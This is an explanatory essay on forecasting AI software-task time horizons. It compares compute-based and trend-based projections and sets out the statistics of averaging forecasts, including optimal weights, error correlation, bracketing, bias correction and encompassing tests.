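# Combining compute-based and trend-based forecasts of AI capabilities

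## Two ways to forecast AI capability and what combining them means

Forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a given future date in two main ways. In a *compute-chain forecast*, or structural forecast, they project two causes of capability growth, the computing power developers will use for training and improvements in algorithms, and convert the result into capability. In a *direct trend forecast*, they fit a curve to past values of a capability measure and extend it, without modeling the causes. Combining the two means making one forecast from both, most simply by taking their mean.

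Suppose we want to forecast how long a software task the best AI will complete at the end of 2028. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. An AI's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, say 40 hours, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The end of 2028 is just over 25 months after that update, which allows seven more doublings. The direct trend forecast is therefore about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

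The compute-based forecast starts with spending. This illustration assumes that spending on the largest training run triples every year, that a dollar buys a third more computing each year, and that better algorithms make the same computing 2.5 times as effective each year. Training compute, adjusted for algorithms, then grows tenfold a year and about 130-fold by the end of 2028. The illustration also assumes that, in the past, each tenfold increase has come with a horizon six times as long. Starting from the same 40 hours, the forecast horizon for the end of 2028 is about 1,800 hours, a little under a year of full-time work.

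### The compute chain, link by link

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a model that sets out each link separately. Its rates are now out of date, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

The first link in the chain is spending. Developers seldom disclose what training runs cost, so outsiders have to estimate the early links. Epoch put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, based on what it called a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. In the model, spending grows quickly at first and slows as it nears a ceiling, which Epoch set between 0.014% and 1.5% of the world's yearly output.

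Epoch then estimated how much computing a dollar buys, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point). It divided the number of operations a top graphics processor performs over its service life by a price of $5,000, which gives about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, the $61 million buys roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Algorithmic progress is harder to estimate. Epoch started from an estimate for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In that estimate, the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor of 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude) each year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8 to 6. Progress in other kinds of model might be faster or slower, so Epoch then applied a multiplier from a poll of its own staff.

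Training compute times this algorithmic factor is *effective compute*, the amount of computing a developer would have needed to reach the same performance had algorithms stood still:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic factor

Because the links multiply, an error in one of them carries through to the final forecast. If spending in the illustration above doubled each year instead of tripling, the forecast for the end of 2028 would drop from 1,800 hours to about 900.

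The last link converts effective compute into capability. Epoch used a scaling law, an equation that estimates how well a language model will predict text, given its size and amount of training data. Epoch used this to estimate the effective compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The result was a probability that such AI would arrive by a given year (57% by 2030), not a forecast of performance on software tasks. Forecasting that performance requires replacing the last link with a curve that relates effective compute to time horizon across past models.

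### The direct trend, step by step

The forecaster first chooses a measure and usually keeps only the models that set a record when they came out. The second step is to look at the shape of the growth. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the exponential is much the best fit. Exponential growth becomes a straight line once one takes logarithms, so the third step is to fit

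log₂(horizon) = a + b × time

where b is the number of doublings per year. The last step is to extend the line to the target date.

Most of the judgment in a direct trend forecast is in deciding how much past data to fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the slower rate gives about 600 hours at the end of 2028, the faster rate gives about 2,400, and the 3.6-month doubling time from the latest update gives 5,100. All three are direct trend forecasts of the same quantity, yet they differ by more than the two routes in the opening example.

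Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extrapolated a different measure, a general capability score built from many tests. They found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and projected about 4.4 units for October 2028. They then used a line fitted between capability scores and the logarithm of time horizon to convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and so cannot anticipate a slowdown. A compute chain can in principle, and Epoch includes a ceiling on spending for that purpose, but every link in the chain needs its own estimate.

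### What the measures record

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half. The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can manage, rather than how long the AI works, since the AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

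The latest published time horizon is a working week, for GPT-6 Astra. It comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks, and the update added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

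**Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).** A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many of them on one scale by the method of Ho and colleagues, who assumed that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is a slope for each benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores, which in the paper number 1,324, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither dates nor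 training compute, so the result can be used to test either kind of forecast.

Epoch rescales the scores to larger numbers for its public index. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now appear to lead, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A single score also hides specialisation, such as GPT-6 Astra's 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering.

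**Pretraining loss.** In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at nine tenths the loss would be 0.11. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

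In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that it is now falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times the pace before February 2026. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. The levels are hard to compare between developers because different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out.

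Loss belongs inside the compute chain, between effective compute and capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a forecast based on loss alone would have given them similar capability scores. They scored 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the difference mostly to reinforcement learning.

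### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

The *error* of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an error in a direct forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, already measured about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). By November the horizon was a working week, so the trend forecast was too low by at least one doubling with some weeks of the year left, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

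We can define the usual error measures using an invented example with three target dates. The errors in brackets are measured in doublings, so a forecast of 4 hours for an outcome of 8 hours has an error of −1.

| Target date | Outcome | Compute-chain forecast | Direct trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 hours | 2 hours (−2) | 4 hours (−1) |
| Second | 16 hours | 8 hours (−1) | 32 hours (+1) |
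| Third | 32 hours | 32 hours (0) | 32 hours (0) |

*Bias* is the average error. It is −1 for the compute chain, which tends to forecast too low, and 0 for the direct trend. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which is (4 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.67 for the chain and (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 for the trend. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large misses more weight. The square root of the MSE, called the *RMSE*, is in doublings again, and is 1.29 for the chain and 0.82 for the trend.

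MSE also equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how much the errors scatter around their own average. For the chain forecast, that is 1 + 0.67. Without its bias, the chain forecast would be exactly as accurate as the trend forecast, but a forecaster learns the bias only after the outcomes are known, and three dates are very few to estimate it from.

*Error correlation* measures how much the two forecasts miss in the same direction at the same time, after accounting for each one's bias. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.5 here. If two forecasts always miss together, combining them does little to reduce the error.

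A *backtest* measures such errors without years of waiting. The forecaster hides all data after some past date, fits the method to the rest and scores it on the hidden part. A sound backtest uses the data as they stood at the time, which can differ from today's. For example, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026.

Doublings, or any other logarithmic unit, suit these errors better than hours do. In the table, the chain's first forecast is too low by a factor of four and the trend's second is too high by a factor of two, but in hours the second miss looks worse, at 16 hours against 6. Because the quantity grows so fast, an MSE in hours would depend almost entirely on the last date or two. Taking logarithms also turns the compute chain's multiplied links into a sum, which shows how much each link contributed to a miss. ECI and pretraining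 loss need no conversion. Ho and colleagues found ECI-type scores roughly proportional to the logarithm of time horizon, and loss is already an average of logarithms.

Equal steps on the log scale are not always equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

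### What two forecasts must share before anyone averages them

Averaging two forecasts makes sense only if both refer to the same quantity, on the same date and the same scale. The quantity is the easiest to get wrong, because "time horizon" can mean success half the time or 80% of the time, on benchmark tasks or on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons inferred from ECI with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work, and found that the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. An average of the inferred and observed horizons would not be a forecast of either one.

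Forecasts also need to use the same date and units before they are averaged. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, and at their rate of growth it would be about one and a half times as long by the end of December. They appear to mean calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their published formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, and that is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks, of which only the first is close to 17. Reading the figure as 40-hour weeks would understate it by a factor of about four, even before it was averaged with a forecast in working hours.

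The two answers in the opening example match in all these respects. Their equal-weight average is about 3,000 hours in log units (3,450 in plain hours). The first question is whether that is a better forecast than 1,800 or 5,100. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 that an average can have a smaller error than either of its parts, but it does not always, and few people have tested such averages on AI data. If averaging helps, a forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each forecast, given that the two may share some errors. The gap between them, here a factor of nearly three, may also be informative. It could be ordinary noise, a bad estimate somewhere in the chain, or an early sign that the trend is about to break.

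## When an average has a smaller error than either forecast

Bates and Granger's first example used two sets of forecasts of the airline passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other from a Box-Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve monthly errors. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing and 188 for the Box-Jenkins model. The plain average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 150, a fifth less than that of the Box-Jenkins model.

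In July the exponential smoothing forecast was 24 too high and the Box-Jenkins forecast was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. Averaging helped much less in March, when both forecasts were too low, by 18 and 24, and their average was 21 too low. Over the whole year the correlation between the two sets of errors was about 0.55, low enough that averaging could cancel a fair amount of the error.

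Barnard had already tried this average in 1963, as Clements (2017) notes in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*. Bates and Granger improved on this by letting the weights differ and working out which weights give the smallest error.

### The optimal weights

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, that their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and that the correlation between the errors is r. (For an unbiased forecast, the standard deviation of the errors is the same thing as the RMSE.) Give forecast 1 a weight of w₁ and forecast 2 the rest. The error of the combination is then the same weighted average of the two errors, and its variance is

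V = w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)r s₁s₂

As w₁ changes, V follows a U-shaped curve. At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero:

2w₁s₁² − 2(1 − w₁)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w₁)r s₁s₂ = 0

Solving for w₁ gives the optimal weight:

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

Putting this weight back into the first equation gives the smallest variance that any weighted average of the two can have:

V = s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

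This can't be larger than the variance of the better forecast, because giving that forecast all the weight is one of the options.

The denominator in both formulas is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. If w₁ differs from its optimal value by d, the MSE rises by d² times this variance. In the airline example, equal weights gave an MSE of 150.0. The optimal weights, calculated afterwards from all twelve errors, were 0.47 and 0.53, and would have lowered the MSE only to 149.9.

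Now suppose one forecast is better than the other, with s₁ = 0.3 and s₂ = 0.4 in log10 units, where one unit is a factor of ten. The better forecast typically misses by a factor of 2 and the weaker one by a factor of 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of AI forecasts.

| Error correlation r | Optimal weights | RMSE, optimal weights | RMSE, weights 0.64 and 0.36 | RMSE, equal weights |
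|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.288 | 0.292 | 0.304 |
| 0.75 | 1 and 0 | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.328 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 and −0.53 | 0.284 | 0.328 | 0.341 |

With uncorrelated errors, the best combination has an RMSE of 0.24, a fifth below the better forecast's 0.3, and equal weights do nearly as well. At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination gives the weaker forecast a weight of 0.23 and still helps a little. An equal-weight average gives the weaker forecast too much weight, and its RMSE of 0.304 is slightly worse than that of the better forecast alone.

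The fourth column shows the result of ignoring the correlation and setting the weights from the two variances only. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Bates and Granger recommended this when the correlation is hard to estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, the result is only slightly worse (0.292 instead of 0.288). At 0.9, it is worse than using the better forecast alone.

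### Why weights turn negative

The last row of the table looks strange because the weaker forecast gets a weight of −0.53 and the combined error is smaller than at a correlation of 0.75.

When forecast 1 is too high by some amount, forecast 2 is on average too high by r × s₂/s₁ times that amount. With a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 1.2, so forecast 2 tends to have the same error as forecast 1, but a fifth larger. If forecast 2 is the higher of the two, both are therefore probably too high, and the best guess lies below forecast 1. Giving forecast 2, the weaker forecast, a negative weight moves the combination in that direction.

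The factor r × s₂/s₁ exceeds one exactly when r is greater than s₁/s₂, which is 0.75 here. Below that correlation, the weaker forecast is, on average, on the same side of the better forecast as the outcome, so it should get a positive weight, which falls to zero when r reaches 0.75.

A negative weight puts the combination outside the range of the two forecasts. The weights in the last row, applied to the forecasts of 1,800 and 5,100 hours for the end of 2028, give about 1,000 hours if the compute chain is the better forecast and about 8,900 hours if the direct trend is. To publish either number, a forecaster would need to be very sure of the error correlation and of which forecast is better.

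Forecasters are seldom that sure. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that the optimal weights are least stable when the correlation is high and the two forecasts are about equally accurate. At a correlation of 0.95, for example, forecast 2 should get a weight of −0.38 if its typical error is 10% larger than forecast 1's, and 1.45 if it is 10% smaller. Forecasters would need a long record to tell those two cases apart.

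The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. In the running example, the negative weight lowers the RMSE from 0.300 to 0.284 when the correlation estimate is correct. If the true correlation is instead 0.5, the same weights raise the RMSE to 0.40, which matches that of the weaker forecast.

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero, which here means using the better forecast alone. Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cutoff. When they tuned the cutoff on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, they beat the equal-weight average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. That survey has many forecasters and a long history to use for tuning.

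### When equal weights beat the better forecast

An equal-weight average needs no estimates of s₁, s₂ or r. But whether it beats the better forecast still depends on them. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, splits the error variance of an average into a part from the forecasts' own variances and a part from the covariances between them. For two forecasts the result is

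V = (s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂) / 4

Let forecast 1 be the better one. The average beats it if V is less than s₁². Multiplying by four, dividing by s₁² and writing k for the ratio s₂/s₁ turns this into

k² + 2rk − 3 < 0

which holds for positive k only if

s₂/s₁ < −r + √(r² + 3)

| Error correlation r | Largest s₂/s₁ at which the average is still no worse than the better forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
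| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better forecast as long as the weaker forecast's errors are less than 73% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, they must be less than 5% larger. In the running example, s₂/s₁ is 1.33, so the average beats the better forecast only if the correlation is below 0.46. The airline forecasts had a ratio of 1.02, well below the limit of 1.27 for their correlation of 0.55.

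Published economic forecasts often belong in the bottom rows of this table. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, looked at 1,229 pairs of forecasters who had predicted US economic growth since 1980. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few had a correlation below 0.4, and the most common value was close to 1. The forecasters in a pair also tended to be about equally accurate, which favors a simple average, because equal weights are optimal for two forecasts whenever s₁ = s₂.

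Even when the average has a smaller error than either forecast, the gain can be small. If two unbiased forecasts each have error variance s² and their errors have correlation r, the error variance of their average is s²(1 + r)/2. The average therefore has an RMSE 29% below that of either forecast at a correlation of 0, 13% below at 0.5, and 2.5% below at 0.9, so the correlation between errors matters a lot when choosing which forecasts to combine.

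### What averaging guarantees

So far the results have been about typical errors over many dates. There is also an exact result for a single date, with no assumptions about bias or correlation. If the two errors are e₁ and e₂, then

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)²/4

The difference e₁ − e₂ is the gap between the forecasts, because the outcome cancels. So the squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap. The gap can be calculated once both forecasts are known. For the 2028 forecasts, the gap is 0.45 in log10 units, and a quarter of its square is 0.051.

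Whatever happens in 2028, the squared error of the average will be 0.051 less than the mean squared error of the two forecasts. In other words, averaging is a better policy than tossing a coin to decide which forecast to use. It is not necessarily better than using the more accurate one. Suppose the actual horizon turns out to be 10,000 hours:

| Forecast | Hours | Too low by a factor of | Squared error (log10 units) |
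|---|---|---|---|
| Compute chain | 1,800 | 5.6 | 0.555 |
| Direct trend | 5,100 | 2.0 | 0.086 |
| Average | about 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.269 |

The mean of the two forecasts' squared errors is 0.320. The averaged forecast's squared error is 0.051 lower, but still three times that of the direct trend.

A larger gap between two forecasts increases the guaranteed gain from averaging, but it also means that at least one forecast has an error of at least half the gap. The identity only compares the average with the individual forecasts, and two forecasts that disagree widely may both be poor.

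### Bracketing

The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than both on a given date only if the outcome falls between them. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this *bracketing*. They found that people often underrate averaging because they think the average of two judges' estimates will be no more accurate than the average judge. This belief is wrong if the two estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth.

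*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives a simple example. The true value is 100 and two people estimate 110 and 120. The average of their estimates is off by 15, which is also the average of their errors, 10 and 20. If the second person estimates 80 instead, that person's error is still 20, but the average of the two estimates is 95, which is off by only 5.

An average can have a smaller error than either forecast only if the forecasts bracket the outcome, but bracketing isn't enough. If the better forecast is too low by a and the other is too high by b, the average is off by (b − a)/2, which is less than a only if b is less than 3a. The forecasts for 2028 bracket any outcome between 1,800 and 5,100 hours, but their average in log units would be closer than either only for outcomes between about 2,300 and 3,900 hours.

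In the airline data, the two forecasts bracketed the outcome in five of the twelve months. In January and May, the Box-Jenkins error was exactly three times the exponential smoothing error and in the opposite direction, so the average only tied with exponential smoothing. In August, the average was worse than the Box-Jenkins forecast. The average beat both forecasts only in February and July. It still had the lowest MSE for the year, because exponential smoothing was the better forecast in seven months and Box-Jenkins in four, with one tie. An average can have the smallest error over a long record even if it is not often the best forecast on a single date.

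The correlation between two forecasts' errors largely determines how often they bracket the outcome. If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors follow a bell curve, the outcome falls between them half the time at a correlation of 0, a third of the time at 0.5 and about one time in seven at 0.9. Bracketing is rarer still when both forecasts are biased in the same direction. Wang and colleagues think it is rare in practice, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

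Herzog and Hertwig tested whether averaging helps more when the estimates draw on different information. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, then to estimate them again. When students just repeated the task, their two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date 8% of the time, and averaging them reduced the error by 0.3%. Another group first had to think of reasons why their original answer might be wrong. Their estimates fell on opposite sides 14% of the time, and averaging reduced the error by 4.1%. Averaging one student's estimate with another student's worked better still, reducing the error by 7.1%, although the two estimates fell on opposite sides only 18% of the time, so even two different people usually erred in the same direction.

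### Bias

The formulas for optimal weights assume unbiased forecasts. If the forecasts are biased, the bias of the combination is the weighted average of their biases, so averaging offsets biases in opposite directions but doesn't remove a bias they share.

In the invented three-date example from the first section, the biased compute chain had an MSE of 1.67 and the unbiased direct trend had an MSE of 0.67. An equal-weight average has an MSE of 0.75, slightly worse than the trend alone. If the forecaster could remove the chain's bias first, the average would have an MSE of 0.50 and beat both forecasts. The chain's forecasts contained useful information, but its bias added more error to the average than that information removed.

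Sometimes a combination helps only because it hides a bias that could be corrected directly. Bates and Granger's second example used a straight and an exponential trend line to forecast the output of the gas, electricity and water sector a year ahead from 1950 to 1965. Clements describes a later reanalysis. The sum of squared errors was 263 for the straight line and 84 for the exponential. Combining them with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line lowered the sum to 79, even though the straight line was plainly the wrong shape and fell far behind in the 1960s.

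The combination had a smaller error because the exponential tended to forecast too high and the straight line too low. When the reanalysis corrected each forecast by its own average error up to that year, the exponential alone scored 77, better than the original combination. The optimal weight on the straight line was now −0.22. Both sets of weights came from the full record, so nobody could have used them at the time, but the bias correction used only past errors. Before adding a second forecast, it is therefore worth checking whether a simple adjustment to the first would reduce the error as much.

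A bias can also be temporary. In the airline example, the average was too high in every month from June to December. Liu and Vasnev corrected each month's average by half of the previous month's error, which reduced the MSE from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than the original averaging gave. They found similar corrections useful for US economic forecasts, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead. This method would do little to improve a forecast made in 2026 for the end of 2028, because the error of the previous two-year forecast is out of date by the time anyone can measure it.

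### Letting a regression choose the weights

Granger and Ramanathan (1984) proposed estimating the weights and the bias together, by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts:

outcome = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + error

Here f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts and a is a constant that corrects for bias. If a is zero and b₁ and b₂ must add up to one, the regression gives the Bates-Granger weights. Without those restrictions, it can also correct forecasts that swing too widely, with weights that add up to less than one. Granger and Ramanathan tried the alternatives on forecasts of quarterly hog prices and found the unrestricted version best, including on data they had not used to fit it.

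With the extra freedom, a forecaster must estimate more numbers from the same record. Clemen (1986) replied in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* that restrictions can therefore make the result more accurate, and found small gains from them in forecasts of gross national product. A forecaster with only a handful of past AI forecasts has even more reason to estimate few numbers.

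There is a second difficulty for a quantity like time horizon, which rises steadily. Any two rising series are strongly correlated, so regressing outcomes on forecasts can give a good fit that reflects little more than the shared trend. Clements describes a version that avoids this if both forecasts roughly keep up with the outcome. It regresses the error of one forecast on the gap between the two:

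e₁ = a + λ(f₁ − f₂) + u

The coefficient λ is the weight on forecast 2, a is the bias left in the combination, and u is the part of the error that neither forecast helps predict.

### When one forecast adds nothing

If λ is zero, forecast 2 adds nothing to forecast 1, and econometricians say that forecast 1 *encompasses* forecast 2. This would happen if forecast 2 were forecast 1 plus random noise. In that case the error correlation is s₁/s₂, as in the 0.75 row of the table of optimal weights.

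A less accurate forecast is not necessarily redundant. In the running example, the weaker forecast's optimal weight was still 0.23 at a correlation of 0.5. A poor forecast can also encompass an even poorer one, so encompassing another forecast does not mean that a forecast is good.

In 1973, Granger and Newbold used the idea to set a demanding standard for econometric models, which forecast the economy by modeling its causes. As Clements recounts, they argued that such a model should beat a simple extrapolation of past values, and that averaging in the extrapolation should not improve the model's forecast. A compute chain can be tested against a direct trend in the same way. If λ is clearly above zero when forecast 1 is the chain and forecast 2 is the trend, the trend captures something that the chain misses.

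Averaging may not be the best way to use that missing information. Granger showed in 1989 that averaging forecasts is different from pooling what the forecasters know. Suppose the shared evidence implies a horizon of 2,000 hours. The compute-chain forecaster also knows about a new data center and raises the forecast to 4,000. The trend forecaster doesn't know about the data center but has seen an unrelated test result that also justifies doubling the forecast to 4,000. The average is 4,000 hours, but if the two pieces of news are independent and their effects multiply, someone who knew both would forecast 8,000.

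## Why the two AI forecasts share errors, and when they separate

How much it helps to average the two forecasts depends mostly on how correlated their errors are. Too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to measure that correlation well, but a model of how computing power turns into capability can still show which mistakes affect both forecasts and which affect only one. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived such a model for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

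They started from two steady growth trends between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that developers used for research and training also grew. For OpenAI, whose compute they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, the two growth rates were nearly the same.

### Why horizon growth follows compute growth

The model has two equations. The first turns effective compute into a time horizon:

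Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic factor. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing power developers use to try out ideas. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up progress more. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement becomes harder to find as algorithms get better. Economists have used this equation since 1995 to describe how research produces ideas.

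Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. When algorithms improve very fast, A^(−β) shrinks faster than E^λ grows, so their growth rate falls, and when they improve very slowly, it rises. The growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Compute has grown so fast that, by the paper's estimate, this adjustment is half complete within months.

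Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this becomes

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Together, these give an exponent of 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth implied by a seven-month doubling time. If compute grows only twofold a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, the horizon should take about 14 months to double.

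A forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ and β separately, because the past ratio of the two growth rates contains all of them:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the two compute terms cancel, and the compute-chain forecast extends the past horizon trend. The two forecasts are then identical, so averaging them gives the same number with the same error.

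In the example at the start, the chain gave 1,800 hours for the end of 2028 and the trend gave 5,100, even though compute didn't slow down. The forecasts differed because they were fitted to different periods. The chain used a long-run rule that the horizon grows sixfold for every tenfold increase in effective compute, while the trend used the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If effective compute also grew tenfold a year over those recent months, a chain fitted to the same months would have used a factor of ten instead of six and would also have given about 5,100 hours. A forecaster could get the same gap from two direct trends fitted to different periods.

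### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute when algorithms stay the same, and the slope should be the same for different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

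Across 30 data points, a single slope shared by all models and benchmarks explained 90.6% of the variation in log horizon that remained after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The points leveled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Replacing actual compute with the minimum compute needed to reach the same pretraining loss raised the R² to 0.949.

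The line held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the authors don't call the evidence decisive because it comes from only two families. It also supports only half of the model. Algorithms are fixed within each family, so the test checks how compute turns into capability, but not whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. The model relies on that second claim to make the horizon's growth proportional to compute growth.

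### What a slowdown would do

To see how far the forecasts could separate, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

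The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. For the same reason, the two forecasts are nearly identical for the next year or so and then move further apart each year. If returns to compute diminish, as the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest, the delays are longer, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

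These dates now look too late. If the weeks and months are working time, a one-month horizon in 2029 and a seven-month doubling time imply a one-week horizon in late 2027 or 2028. Kinniment and colleagues measured about a working week in November 2026, although on a newer set of tasks. The simple trend was too slow and the slowdown forecast was slower still, so any average of the two would have been less accurate than the trend alone. Both forecasts relied on growth rates from 2019 to 2025 and missed the same acceleration.

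The projection's main assumption is that compute, rather than research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems doing research could multiply far faster than human staff.

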